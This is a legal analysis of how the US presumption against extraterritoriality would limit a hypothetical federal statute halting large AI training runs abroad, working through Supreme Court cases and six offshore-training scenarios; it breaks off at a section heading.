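# The presumption against extraterritoriality and drafting a US AI halt statute that reaches abroad

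## What the presumption is and what a halt statute would have to reach

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, United States courts read a federal statute as applying only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates that it reaches further. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes applied an early version in *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.* (1909), declining to apply US antitrust law to acts in Central America. The Supreme Court gave the rule its present form in *Morrison* (2010), *RJR Nabisco* (2016) and *Abitron* (2023). Congress can make law for conduct abroad and often has, but courts do not assume that it meant to when the text leaves the matter open.

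Suppose that Congress, in an emergency, prohibits the training of AI systems above a certain size, or lets the President prohibit it. (Here, a "halt statute" is such an act, and a "halt order" is an order that the President or an agency issues under it.) A developer in California stops work at its US sites, sends a dozen engineers to another country and does the same training there. The government prosecutes, and the developer argues that the statute forbids training but doesn't mention training abroad. A court will decide whether the ban applies in two steps. It will first look for a clear sign that the provision applies abroad. If it finds none, it will ask whether the conduct that the provision focuses on took place in the United States.

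Congress has passed no such statute. Perez's study of legal powers to interrupt machines and AI systems, *The Law of Stop* (2026), found no federal regime for stopping AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no existing agency has authority to restrict frontier AI development at its source, and that Congress would have to grant that authority explicitly.

The closest thing to a halt order so far came on June 12, 2026, when, according to Perez, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access by any foreign national to two models from the US developer Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the publicly released one did not return until July 1. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. An order to one company in the United States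 thus affected its customers in every country. But the order concerned access to finished models, and Anthropic complied. A developer that continues its work in another country would be a harder case.

### What there is to halt

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips, in which a developer adjusts a model on data until it acquires its abilities. A run's size is usually measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. Model weights are the numbers that a run produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can operate the model.

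None of this is strongly tied to a place. Weights can cross a border as a file. A run needs a building full of chips, but a developer can rent one, and can pause a run in one country and resume it in another from a saved copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes closing a data centre that is running a rogue AI in its account of an emergency shutdown, and judges this relatively straightforward technically as long as the system has not spread beyond data centres. It would be less straightforward legally if the data centre were outside the United States, in Abu Dhabi for example.

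### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make laws governing people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of its courts to try a case against a particular party. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience, for example by arresting someone, seizing property or switching off a machine.

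A state can have jurisdiction to prescribe a rule without jurisdiction to try people under it or to enforce it. Congress could forbid an American engineer to train a model in Abu Dhabi, and a federal court could try her for it once she returned home. But US marshals could not enter the data centre and cut the power unless the Emirati government agreed. The presumption against extraterritoriality concerns jurisdiction to prescribe, as does most of what a drafter can settle through wording. The limits on trying and enforcing matter mainly when a statute plainly covers someone whom no US court or official can get hold of.

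Writing on AI policy tends to conflate jurisdiction to prescribe with jurisdiction to enforce. *Beyond Training* (2026), which sorts twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems at the stage of use, treats a domestic regulator as having direct authority over firms and users inside its territory and none outside it. That is about right for enforcement but too strong for jurisdiction to prescribe. A drafter who accepted it would give up reach that Congress could have secured by adding a sentence.

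### What international law allows

Customary international law, the body of rules that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding, recognises six bases on which a state may prescribe:

- Territory: a state may regulate conduct, people and things within its borders.
- Effects: it may regulate conduct abroad that has, or that someone intends to have, a substantial effect within its borders.
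- Nationality: it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.
- Passive personality: it may regulate certain conduct abroad that harms its nationals.
- The protective principle: it may regulate certain conduct abroad, even by foreigners, that threatens its security or a few other basic functions of the state.
- Universal jurisdiction: any state may punish a handful of the gravest crimes, such as genocide, wherever they occur and whoever commits them.

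Writers count the bases of jurisdiction differently because some treat effects as a branch of territory. *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace*, a study of who may regulate internet domain names, does this. So does *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which takes its account from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, the American Law Institute's summary of US law in this field. The difference doesn't matter for a halt statute, which would rely mainly on nationality and effects. It could plausibly also rely on the protective principle if Congress finds that a certain kind of training endangers national security. Universal jurisdiction almost certainly would not help, since states have not agreed that training an AI model is a crime.

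For a century, international law has given states wide permission to apply their laws to conduct abroad. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals drowned. Turkey arrested and convicted a French officer. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held, by the barest majority, that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. (A 1958 treaty changed the result for collisions at sea.) The court was much stricter about enforcement, saying that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

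Several states can therefore have valid claims over the same run. Richardson and colleagues list the country where a data centre is located, the country where its operator is based and the country of the users whose data it stores. They point out that a valid claim does not by itself give a government control. International law has no general ranking of these claims, so courts and legislatures manage conflicts between them through comity, which means respecting other states' laws without being strictly required to.

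A defendant in a US court will usually fail by arguing that the United States had no basis in international law to regulate the training, because the involvement of an American company or citizen, or substantial harm in America, provides one. The defendant has a better chance arguing that Congress had the authority but did not use it. The main limit on a halt statute's reach in US courts is therefore a rule for reading statutes, which Congress can overcome by writing clearly.

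Some state AI laws also reach companies outside the state. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply based on where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered; one covers communications with "persons in California". State rules of interpretation and the Constitution's limits on state power determine how far such laws extend. From here on, this report covers only federal statutes.

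### Who would go to court, and how

The developer is the obvious challenger. If an agency orders it to stop a training run abroad, it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs court review of federal agencies, and ask the court to set the order aside as beyond the power Congress granted. The President is not an agency under that act, so a developer challenging a presidential order would ordinarily sue the officials who carry it out. The developer might also wait until the government seeks an injunction, a court order to stop, and then argue in its defence that the statute does not cover training abroad. A federal court can order a company that is properly before it to stop doing something in another country, so the dispute would depend on what the statute covers, even if the data centre is abroad.

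A cloud host, meaning a company that rents out computing capacity, may have even more reason to sue, because an order to cut off a customer abroad could force it to break a contract and perhaps the law of the host country. In a loosely similar case, Microsoft resisted a US warrant for emails that it stored in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the statute behind the warrant did not reach them. Congress amended the statute in 2018 through the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which studies cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, describes the act as a response to obstacles of this kind. The government eventually got its power, but only after years of litigation, which would be too slow in an emergency.

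An investor would go to court if the halt statute or a halt order barred Americans from funding training abroad. It would be in a weaker position to sue if it merely lost money because the government stopped another company's training run, since courts generally leave companies to sue over their own injuries.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI development, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years. An engineer indicted under a halt statute for work done abroad would move to dismiss the indictment, arguing that the acts it describes, even if she did all of them, are no offence because they took place abroad. A defendant in a civil suit can make the same kind of motion. *Morrison* settled that whether a statute covers conduct abroad is a merits question about what the statute prohibits, not a question about the court's power to hear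 the case. The distinction affects procedure, but in both criminal and civil cases the judge can often rule on the statute's reach early, before either side has proved any facts.

### Six test cases

Whether a draft statute works depends on the facts, so the six cases below vary the connecting link, which is the fact a statute uses to tie offshore conduct to the United States. Offshore conduct here means training, hosting, funding or deploying an AI system outside US territory. In each case, a halt order is in force against training runs above a set number of operations, and the people responsible for a run above that limit go ahead anyway.

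**Case 1. A US developer moves a run to a data centre that it owns in the Gulf.** The developer is organised under US law, so it is a US person on any likely definition, but everything physical happens abroad. The Gulf is a realistic setting because large data centres are already planned there. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati firm G42 leads with American partners. Its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, costs $30 billion. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned firm Humain is adding 84 megawatts of capacity, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The host governments have a stake in such sites. The US government does too, which is awkward for a halt statute.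 The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the Emirati campus as part of a partnership between the two governments.

**Case 2. A foreign joint venture does the training, and a US developer owns 49% of it.** The venture is a company under foreign law, so a ban on "US persons" does not obviously include it. A 49% stake is just short of a majority, but the American partner may still supply the designs, the staff and the decisive votes. A controlled foreign entity is a company organised abroad that a US person owns or controls to the degree the statute sets, so whether the venture counts as one depends on the threshold the drafter chooses.

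**Case 3. A foreign developer trains abroad on US-designed chips that it rents from a US cloud company.** This may be the most common of the six patterns. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of value was 56%. These figures are rough, because the researchers could identify no operator for projects that made up 36% of the total value, and they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of the Emirati campus. Still, based on these figures, a statute that binds American cloud companies would probably reach a large part of the world's computing capacity, including chips that left the United States long ago and that a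 new export ban could not recall.

**Case 4. A developer splits one run between Texas and sites abroad.** The sites train a single model, exchanging weight updates as they go. Some of the operations take place on US soil, but perhaps too few to cross the threshold if a court counts only those. The case tests whether a statute regulates the whole run or only the part inside the country.

**Case 5. A foreign developer with no US staff, chips or money trains a model that could harm people in the United States.** The only link to the United States is the model's possible effect there, and that effect would not yet have happened when the order took hold. The government would be acting on a risk, whereas the familiar uses of the effects principle, as in antitrust, mostly concern harm that has already occurred or was plainly intended.

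**Case 6. A foreign government's own laboratory trains the model.** The facts may otherwise match case 5, but the party is now a state, and states are immune from most suits in other states' courts. Congress can remove that immunity in some matters. Law360's *Justices Clear Path For Exxon Damages Claim In Cuba Case* reports a Supreme Court ruling that a statute on property seizures by the Cuban government was enough by itself to remove the immunity of the state-owned entities it targets. That suit sought money from state-owned entities for past seizures. Ordering a government to stop work in its own laboratory would be a much larger step for a US court.

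## Step one: what counts as a clear sign that a statute applies abroad

Suppose a halt statute says: "No person shall conduct a training run above 10²⁶ operations in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce." A court following Supreme Court decisions would find no clear sign that this ban applies abroad, for example to a run that the California developer moves to the Gulf. The Court has held more than once that neither general terms like "no person" nor references to "foreign commerce" are clear enough, even though a drafter might read the first as covering everyone and the second as covering other countries.

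### Aramco and the word "commerce"

In 1979 a Houston subsidiary of the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) hired Ali Boureslan, a US citizen born in Lebanon. A year later he moved to Saudi Arabia to work for Aramco itself, which dismissed him in 1984. He sued both companies under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, alleging that he was dismissed because of his race, religion and national origin. The companies were also American, incorporated in Delaware, and both sides accepted that Congress had the power to regulate the dispute. The US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against him, six to three, in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co* (1991).

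His first argument relied on Title VII's definition of commerce. The statute covers employers whose industry affects commerce, which it defines to include trade "between a State and any place outside thereof". Chief Justice William Rehnquist called this language boilerplate. Congress usually regulates business under its constitutional power over interstate and foreign commerce, so many statutes mention commerce, and if a mention were enough to apply a statute abroad, little would remain of the presumption. Even an express reference to foreign commerce had not been enough in a 1925 case, when the Court rejected a claim over an American railway worker fatally injured thirty miles inside Canada, although the statute covered railways engaged in commerce with foreign nations.

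Boureslan's second argument was better. Title VII exempts employers with respect to aliens who work "outside any State", and he argued that Congress would have had no reason to exempt foreigners working abroad unless the act covered Americans working abroad. The Court replied that nothing in the act distinguished American employers from foreign ones, so on this reading a French company that employed an American in France would have to follow US discrimination law. The Court also noted that the act had no rule for conflicts with foreign law, and that the agency that enforces it could demand evidence only from places in the United States. By contrast, Congress had expressly dealt with foreign law when it extended the Age Discrimination in Employment Act to Americans working abroad.

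In 1952, however, the Court applied the federal trademark statute to an American's acts in Mexico, relying partly on the statute's definition of commerce as all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate. *Abitron* held in 2023 that this definition does not rebut the presumption either, so copying it would not be enough to make a halt statute apply abroad.

Rehnquist ended by noting that Congress could amend Title VII, and within eight months it did, in section 109 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The amendment added US citizens employed in a foreign country to the definition of "employee". It excused employers from complying at a foreign workplace if doing so would break that country's law. If an American employer controls a foreign corporation, courts now presume that the corporation's discrimination is the employer's own. They judge control by four factors, including common management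 and common ownership, without requiring a fixed ownership percentage. The act does not cover foreign companies that no American employer controls.

These clauses answer the Court's main objections, but they did not help Boureslan because Congress applied them only to later conduct. If Congress amended a halt statute after a court loss, the amendment could also leave earlier conduct uncovered, and a developer can finish a training run in a few months.

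### Morrison and the express clause next door

The investors in the US Supreme Court case *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010) alleged misconduct on American soil. National Australia Bank, whose ordinary shares traded only on exchanges outside the United States, bought a Florida mortgage-servicing company called HomeSide in 1998. In 2001 it cut HomeSide's value in its accounts by $450 million and then by another $1.75 billion, and the bank's shares fell. Three Australians who had bought shares abroad before the cuts sued in New York, alleging that HomeSide's executives had rigged its financial models in Florida. They sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities.

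For about four decades, federal appeals courts had decided such cases by asking how much of the fraud or its harm occurred in the United States, and whether Congress would have wanted the law to apply. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected that approach. He held that judges should look for a clear indication in the statute that it applies abroad, rather than guess what Congress would have wanted if it had thought about the case.

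The investors and the US government pointed to three signs in the text. One was the act's definition of interstate commerce, which included communication between a foreign country and a State. The Court rejected that argument, as it had rejected a similar one in *Aramco*. Another was the act's statement of purposes, which mentioned that the prices of traded securities are quoted in foreign countries. Scalia dismissed this as a fleeting reference.

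The third sign was section 30(b), which exempts people who do securities business abroad unless they break rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes to prevent evasion of the act. The exemption seems pointless if the act does not apply abroad. Scalia accepted that this inference was possible, but held that a possible reading is not enough to overcome the presumption. He also asked why Congress would have limited the SEC to rules against evasion, rather than against violations generally, if the act already applied abroad. Authorising rules "to prevent evasion" would probably not be enough to extend a halt statute's ban to a run that a developer had moved abroad.

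Section 30(a) hurt the investors' case most. It forbids brokers to use the US mails and similar means to trade American companies' securities on foreign exchanges in violation of SEC rules. Scalia found that this section contained the clear statement that section 10(b) lacked. Congress would have had little need for it, he reasoned, if the whole act already covered foreign exchanges. He also held that when a statute applies abroad in part, courts limit its reach abroad to what Congress spelled out. The investors then argued that the conduct in Florida was enough. That argument also failed, because section 10(b) covers only purchases and sales made in the United States or involving securities listed on US exchanges.

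An agency also cannot supply a clear sign that the statute lacks. The Court gave no weight to the SEC's broader view of section 10(b), and held that an SEC rule made under the section could reach no further than the section itself. By the same logic, a halt order that named data centres abroad would be open to challenge if the statute authorising it did not address foreign conduct.

When a statute expressly applies one section abroad, that can suggest its other sections apply only domestically, and this inference has decided several whistleblower cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets employees of listed companies sue if their employer punishes them for reporting fraud. A separate section makes it a crime to retaliate against people who inform the authorities, and Congress put that crime under an existing provision for extraterritorial jurisdiction. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006),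 a man who had worked for the company's subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil alleged that it had dismissed him for reporting inflated sales figures. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the civil section did not cover him. One reason was that Congress had expressly extended the criminal section abroad but had not said whether the civil one applied there.

The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in 2014, when a compliance officer for Siemens in China sued under the retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Another section of that act, which Congress wrote in response to *Morrison*, expressly covers foreign securities fraud, but only in cases the government brings. In 2024 a Canadian who worked for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary lost in the Ninth Circuit under both acts. The law firm Severson & Werson's note on that case, *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*, describes the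 test as whether Congress clearly extended "the provision at issue" abroad.

A halt statute could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its training ban covers US persons "wherever located", but its whistleblower protection lacks those words. An engineer at a Gulf data centre who was fired for reporting an illegal training run to Washington would probably have no claim. Each provision, including any ban on funding or duty to report large runs, must have its own words about foreign conduct, or the act must have one clause listing every provision that applies abroad.

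### Kiobel and the word "any"

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum Co.* (2013), Nigerian nationals living in the United States sued Dutch, British and Nigerian oil companies for allegedly helping Nigerian forces commit atrocities in Ogoniland, an oil-producing region. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over "any civil action" by an alien for a tort that violates international law. The plaintiffs could cite the statute's history as well as its text, since piracy was one of the wrongs it was meant to address and pirates operate outside any country's territory.

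Chief Justice John Roberts held that the word "any" does not show that Congress had foreign conduct in mind. Piracy was also weak evidence, because applying US law to a pirate on the high seas does not normally interfere with another state's government of its own territory, while applying it to an oil company in Nigeria does. All the relevant conduct had occurred abroad, and the companies' mere presence in the United States was not enough to make the statute apply. "No person" in the sample ban would be no clearer a sign than "any civil action".

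In *Cisco v. Doe*, the US Supreme Court (2026) held that courts may no longer create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, because Congress is better placed to decide who may sue. The presumption now matters little in Alien Tort cases, but *Kiobel*'s reading of "any" applies to other statutes too.

### RJR Nabisco and reach borrowed from other statutes

*RJR Nabisco* matters to anyone who hopes to do without an express clause, because the Court found a clear sign in a statute that lacked one. The European Community and 26 of its member states sued the American tobacco company under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), accusing it of joining a money-laundering scheme. They alleged that traffickers sold drugs in Europe for euros, and that a chain of brokers and wholesalers used the money to pay for large shipments of RJR's cigarettes. Among other things,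 RICO prohibits acquiring or running an enterprise through a pattern of listed crimes, called predicates.

In the US Supreme Court's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), all seven justices who took part agreed that RICO's prohibitions cover some conduct abroad. RICO itself never mentions foreign conduct, but several of the crimes it lists as predicates do. One covers certain dealings in criminal proceeds outside the United States when the defendant is a US person. Another, killing an American abroad, can only occur outside the country. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that by listing such crimes Congress had clearly indicated that RICO applies to them wherever they occur.

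RICO applies abroad only to the extent that each predicate offense does. The appeals court found that the money-laundering and terrorism-support statutes applied abroad in the circumstances alleged, but that the mail-fraud and wire-fraud statutes did not. The plaintiffs' fraud claims therefore required conduct in the United States that satisfied every element of the crime, and the appeals court found that they had alleged it. A halt statute could also base its foreign reach on other laws, for example by treating a breach of an export-control rule that already applies abroad as a breach of the halt. Its reach would then be subject to that rule's limits. Alito described RICO as a rare statute for rebutting the presumption without an express statement that it applies abroad.

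RJR also argued that RICO's focus was the enterprise and that the enterprise had to be American. Alito answered that a court looks for a statute's focus only if the statute fails step one. Once a provision passes, it covers all the foreign conduct that its words describe, subject to any limits Congress wrote. RICO, for example, requires that the enterprise engage in or significantly affect commerce that directly involves the United States, because the Court did not read "foreign commerce" to mean all commerce abroad. This should worry a drafter who adds only "this Act applies to conduct outside the United States". On its face, that sentence would extend the sample ban very far, perhaps even to the foreign developer in case 5, who has no American staff, chips or money.

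The justices split four to three over private suits. RICO lets "any person injured in his business or property" by a violation sue for three times the damage. Alito's majority held that this provision needed its own clear sign that it applied abroad, separate from any in the prohibitions it enforces, and found none. A private plaintiff must therefore prove an injury in the United States. Private suits are especially likely to cause friction with other countries, he argued, because no prosecutor first decides whether a case is worth that friction. In *Morrison*, France had objected that American private suits would interfere with its own choices about how to enforce securities law. The European plaintiffs lost because they had given up their claims for injuries in the United States.

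Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that because the right to sue refers directly to violations of RICO's prohibitions, it should take its reach from them, just as they take theirs from the predicates they list. She also noted that the defendants were American companies and, according to the complaint, had directed the scheme from the United States. In the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026), the law professor William Dodge also finds the two halves of the decision hard to reconcile. Foreign plaintiffs can still sue in some cases, however. The same blog's *Two New Supreme Court Decisions on the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* describes *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023), in which the Court voted six to three to let a civil RICO suit proceed because the alleged scheme was to hide assets from someone who had won a judgment in a US court.

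The domestic-injury rule does not bind the government when it sues under RICO, so it would matter to a halt statute mainly if Congress wanted competitors or members of the public to help enforce the ban. A smaller risk, which also affects the government, comes from Alito's statement that courts must look for a clear sign even when a statute "merely confers jurisdiction". Read literally, that could apply to the general statute that gives federal courts power over federal crimes, which does not mention foreign conduct. Dodge knows of no court that has read it this way, and the Fourth Restatement rejects the reading, but he compares the phrase to a loaded gun. A halt statute can remove the risk with one sentence giving federal courts jurisdiction over violations committed abroad.

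### How clear is clear enough?

*Morrison* and *RJR Nabisco* both allow a court to consult context, and neither requires a set form of words. Rehnquist sounded stricter in *Aramco*, where he wrote of the "need to make a clear statement". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the presumption had never required one and that a court should apply it only after exhausting the ordinary evidence of what Congress meant, including the history of the bill. The Court has never quite settled whether a clear statement is required. But in its main cases since 2010, only RICO has passed step one, which suggests that the standard is demanding in practice.

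The latest decision does not appear to make a clear sign any easier to show. Federal immigration law provides for the inspection of anyone who "arrives in the United States" and lets that person apply for asylum. From 2016, US officials at the Mexican border limited how many people could cross each day, and asylum seekers they had stopped on the Mexican side sued. The Ninth Circuit held that a person who meets a US official at the line has arrived, even while still in Mexico. Twelve of its judges dissented in the court's *Order Amending Opinion and Denying Rehearing En Banc* (2025), citing the presumption among other grounds. In the US Supreme Court's *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026), six justices sided with the dissenters.

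Alito's majority opinion rests mostly on the ordinary meaning of "arrives in". He added that the presumption would "tip the scale" if the text left any doubt, because nothing in the text showed an unmistakable intent to require inspections of people outside the country. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Immigration and Citizenship*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the case was "far afield" from the Court's earlier uses of the presumption because it concerned the conduct of US officers.

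In *Al Otro Lado*, the Court used the presumption to choose between two readings of an everyday phrase, which Alito acknowledged was a somewhat different use of it. The definitions in a halt statute therefore matter as much as its clause on foreign conduct. For example, a ban on large training runs by "developers operating in the United States" could cover every run by a developer with American operations, or only the runs it carries out on American soil. After *Al Otro Lado*, a court would probably choose the narrower meaning unless something else in the act clearly indicated the broader one.

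### The older exception for crimes against the government

A halt statute would probably include criminal penalties, and an old case seems to excuse prosecutors from having to show a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the master and the engineer of a US government ship conspired with two men in Rio de Janeiro to order 1,000 tons of fuel oil, take delivery of 600, and share the money that the government's shipping corporation would pay for the rest. The Court allowed the prosecution even though the fraud statute did not mention conduct abroad.

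Chief Justice William Howard Taft distinguished two kinds of crime. Crimes against private people or property, such as murder and robbery, disturb the peace of a particular community, so Congress must say so if it means to punish them abroad. Other criminal laws protect the government against obstruction or fraud. These offences can happen anywhere, and Taft thought courts could infer from the nature of the crime that the law applies abroad.

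*Morrison* condemned similar reasoning about what Congress must have wanted, and the lower courts disagree about how much of *Bowman* survives. The Seventh Circuit still applies *Bowman*, reasoning that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. In *United States v. Vilar* (2013), a securities-fraud prosecution, the Second Circuit held that the presumption also applies to criminal statutes, except those that protect the government's right to defend itself.

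The District of Columbia Circuit was stricter in *United States v. Garcia Sota* (2020). Members of a Mexican cartel had shot two US immigration agents in Mexico, killing one. The court threw out the convictions under the statute against murdering federal officers, even though that statute looks like a clear example of Taft's second kind. Its reason was that the statute did not mention conduct abroad, whereas a neighbouring statute on the murder of protected officials did. In 2021 Congress added a sentence extending the officer-murder statute to conduct abroad.

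If the murder of a federal agent can fall outside *Bowman*, a training run is unlikely to fall within it. The government would argue that a halt statute protects national security. The developer would reply that its run neither defrauds nor obstructs the government, and that Congress passed the ban to protect the public. *Bowman* would not help with civil fines or an injunction to stop a run, which are likely to matter more in an emergency than a prison sentence years later. It also left open whether the court could punish the one British conspirator, who had not been caught. A drafter who relied on *Bowman* would invite years of argument that one sentence applying the statute abroad could avoid.

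### The reasons for the presumption, and its critics

The basis for the presumption has changed over time. Courts before 1909 drew it from international law, and *American Banana* then based it on comity, according to Dodge's history in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*. The modern Court mostly gives two reasons, both found in *RJR Nabisco*. Applying US law to conduct in other countries can cause international discord, and Congress usually has domestic matters in mind when it legislates. *Kiobel* added a third reason, the separation of powers, under which judges should not set foreign policy by extending a statute further than Congress and the President have chosen.

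The concern about discord only partly explains the rule, because *Morrison* applies the presumption even when no conflict with foreign law is likely. The plaintiffs in *RJR Nabisco* were foreign governments, and they assured the Court that their suit respected other states' sovereignty. Alito replied that the same rule would govern later suits by private plaintiffs, who might be less careful, and he refused to make the statute's reach depend on whether the affected state consents. His reply is fair if one thinks judges are bad at predicting diplomatic trouble, but the rule will block some suits that no other country objects to.

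Other critics would drop the presumption where a statute is plainly about international matters. Justice Harry Blackmun took that view in his 1993 dissent, when the Court allowed the government to turn back Haitian refugees at sea. Opinio Juris' *Wrong in 1993, Still Wrong in 2026* (2026) uses his dissent to criticize *Al Otro Lado*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Al Otro Lado CAC Amicus Brief* (2026) argued from history that the presumption mainly keeps statutes within the limits of US authority, so it should not apply where the United States has authority and control. On either view, a halt statute that doesn't mention conduct abroad might still reach an American company's run in the Gulf, because the AI industry is international and the United States may regulate its own companies. The majority in *Al Otro Lado* applied the presumption anyway.

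Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Ginsburg, made the fullest case against the modern rule in his separate opinion in *Morrison*. He agreed that the Australian plaintiffs should lose, but he thought the presumption was useful only as a rule of thumb. In his view, it showed that section 10(b) does not cover a fraud with no American element, which nobody disputed. The parties disagreed about how much American involvement is enough, and the appeals courts had spent decades working out an answer that Congress and the SEC had left in place. Under his approach, a statute that doesn't say whether it applies abroad might well cover a developer that planned and directed a Gulf run from California.

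Scalia answered that the courts had produced several tests rather than one, and that the Second Circuit, which led in developing them, had admitted it could point to no statutory language behind its conclusions. With a fixed presumption, Congress at least knows in advance how courts will read its statutes. Stevens was more persuasive about fairness to the Congress of 1934, which could not have known that courts would one day treat its silence so strictly. That point would do little for a halt statute, because *Morrison* would have been available to its drafters.

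## Step two: what a statute that is silent about foreign conduct still covers

A statute that fails step one still applies inside the United States, and a case with foreign facts can count as domestic if the relevant conduct happened there. The California developer that moves its run to the Gulf may have designed the model in San Francisco, hired the engineers there and paid for the computing from an American bank account. Whether any of this helps the government depends on the provision's focus, meaning the conduct it regulates or the parties or interests it protects. A court identifies the focus, works out what conduct is relevant to it, and asks where that conduct took place. The provision applies if that conduct took place in the United States and does not apply if it took place abroad, regardless of where other events happened.

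Judges look for the focus mainly in the provision's verbs and what those verbs act on, and they also read any provision that works together with it. They can still disagree. In the dispute over emails Microsoft kept in Ireland, nobody disputed where the servers were, but Second Circuit judges disagreed about the focus of the statute on warrants for stored data. A panel thought the focus was users' privacy, which would be invaded in Dublin, where the emails were kept, so the warrant was an attempt to apply the statute abroad. Other judges thought the focus was disclosure to the government, which would occur in the United States. The court split four to four on whether to rehear the case.

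### Morrison's transaction test

The Australian investors in *Morrison* lost even though they alleged fraud in Florida. Scalia wrote that few cases about foreign conduct lack all contact with the United States, and that the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if it gave way whenever some domestic activity was involved.

Section 10(b) prohibits deception only in connection with a trade in securities, so he concluded that its focus is the trade. The resulting rule, which lawyers call the transaction test, requires a US-listed security or a trade made in the United States.

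Under this test, the place of the deception does not matter. An executive who lies in Sydney about shares that trade in New York can violate section 10(b), but one who lies in Florida about shares that trade only in Sydney does not. A court could likewise focus on one element of a halt statute's ban and ignore a great deal of American activity around it.

It is harder to tell whether a trade outside an exchange is domestic. In *Absolute Activist v. Ficeto* (2012), the Second Circuit held that such a trade is domestic if title passes in the United States, or if one side becomes irrevocably bound there to pay or deliver. In 2014 the same court limited that rule in a case brought by hedge funds that had made contracts whose value tracked Volkswagen's shares. The funds accused Porsche of lying in Germany about its plans to take over Volkswagen. The court assumed that the contracts were domestic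 but dismissed the claims because they were so predominantly foreign. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in a 2018 case about Toshiba, reasoning that *Morrison* had made the location of the trade decisive. Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, some courts may decline to apply a statute even when a domestic act satisfies its words.

### A domestic act with foreign consequences

*WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018) is the most useful step-two case for the government. WesternGeco owned patents on a system for surveying the ocean floor, which it used in surveys for oil and gas companies. Its competitor ION made components in the United States and shipped them to customers abroad. Those customers assembled the components into a system indistinguishable from WesternGeco's and began to compete with WesternGeco, according to Justia's *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp* (2018).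 The jury awarded WesternGeco $12.5 million in royalties and $93.4 million for profits lost on foreign contracts, according to JD Supra. An appeals court struck out the award for lost profits because the conduct that caused the losses took place abroad.

The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas skipped step one, as courts may, and began with the statute's focus. The damages provision compensates patent owners for infringement, so he looked at the kind of infringement involved. ION had violated a ban on supplying certain components "in or from the United States" for assembly abroad. That ban regulates the act of supply, and ION had supplied the parts from the United States. The lost contracts were "merely incidental" to the infringement, in the words of the opinion quoted by Justia.

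Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, thought this let American patents govern foreign markets. He imagined a company that infringes a patent by building one prototype microchip in a US laboratory, then makes and sells the chips abroad. Only the prototype infringes, but he argued that the majority's reasoning would let the patent owner claim the profits it lost to all the foreign sales. Thomas did not need to decide how much of a causal link a plaintiff must show, and the objection remains fair for patent damages. A halt statute would face it less often, since the government would mostly seek to stop conduct rather than collect lost profits.

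A ban on sending chips, training code or model weights out of the United States would therefore probably need no clause about foreign conduct. Sending them is a domestic act, even if the purpose of the ban is to prevent training abroad. But the same patent provision shows a limit of such a ban. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), Microsoft had sent foreign computer makers a master copy of Windows, which they copied to install on their machines. The Court held that Microsoft had not supplied those copies from the United States, and it relied partly on the presumption. By analogy, a ban on supplying weights from the United States would cover the first transfer of a file, but perhaps not the copies that someone in Abu Dhabi makes from it.

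### Decisions at headquarters

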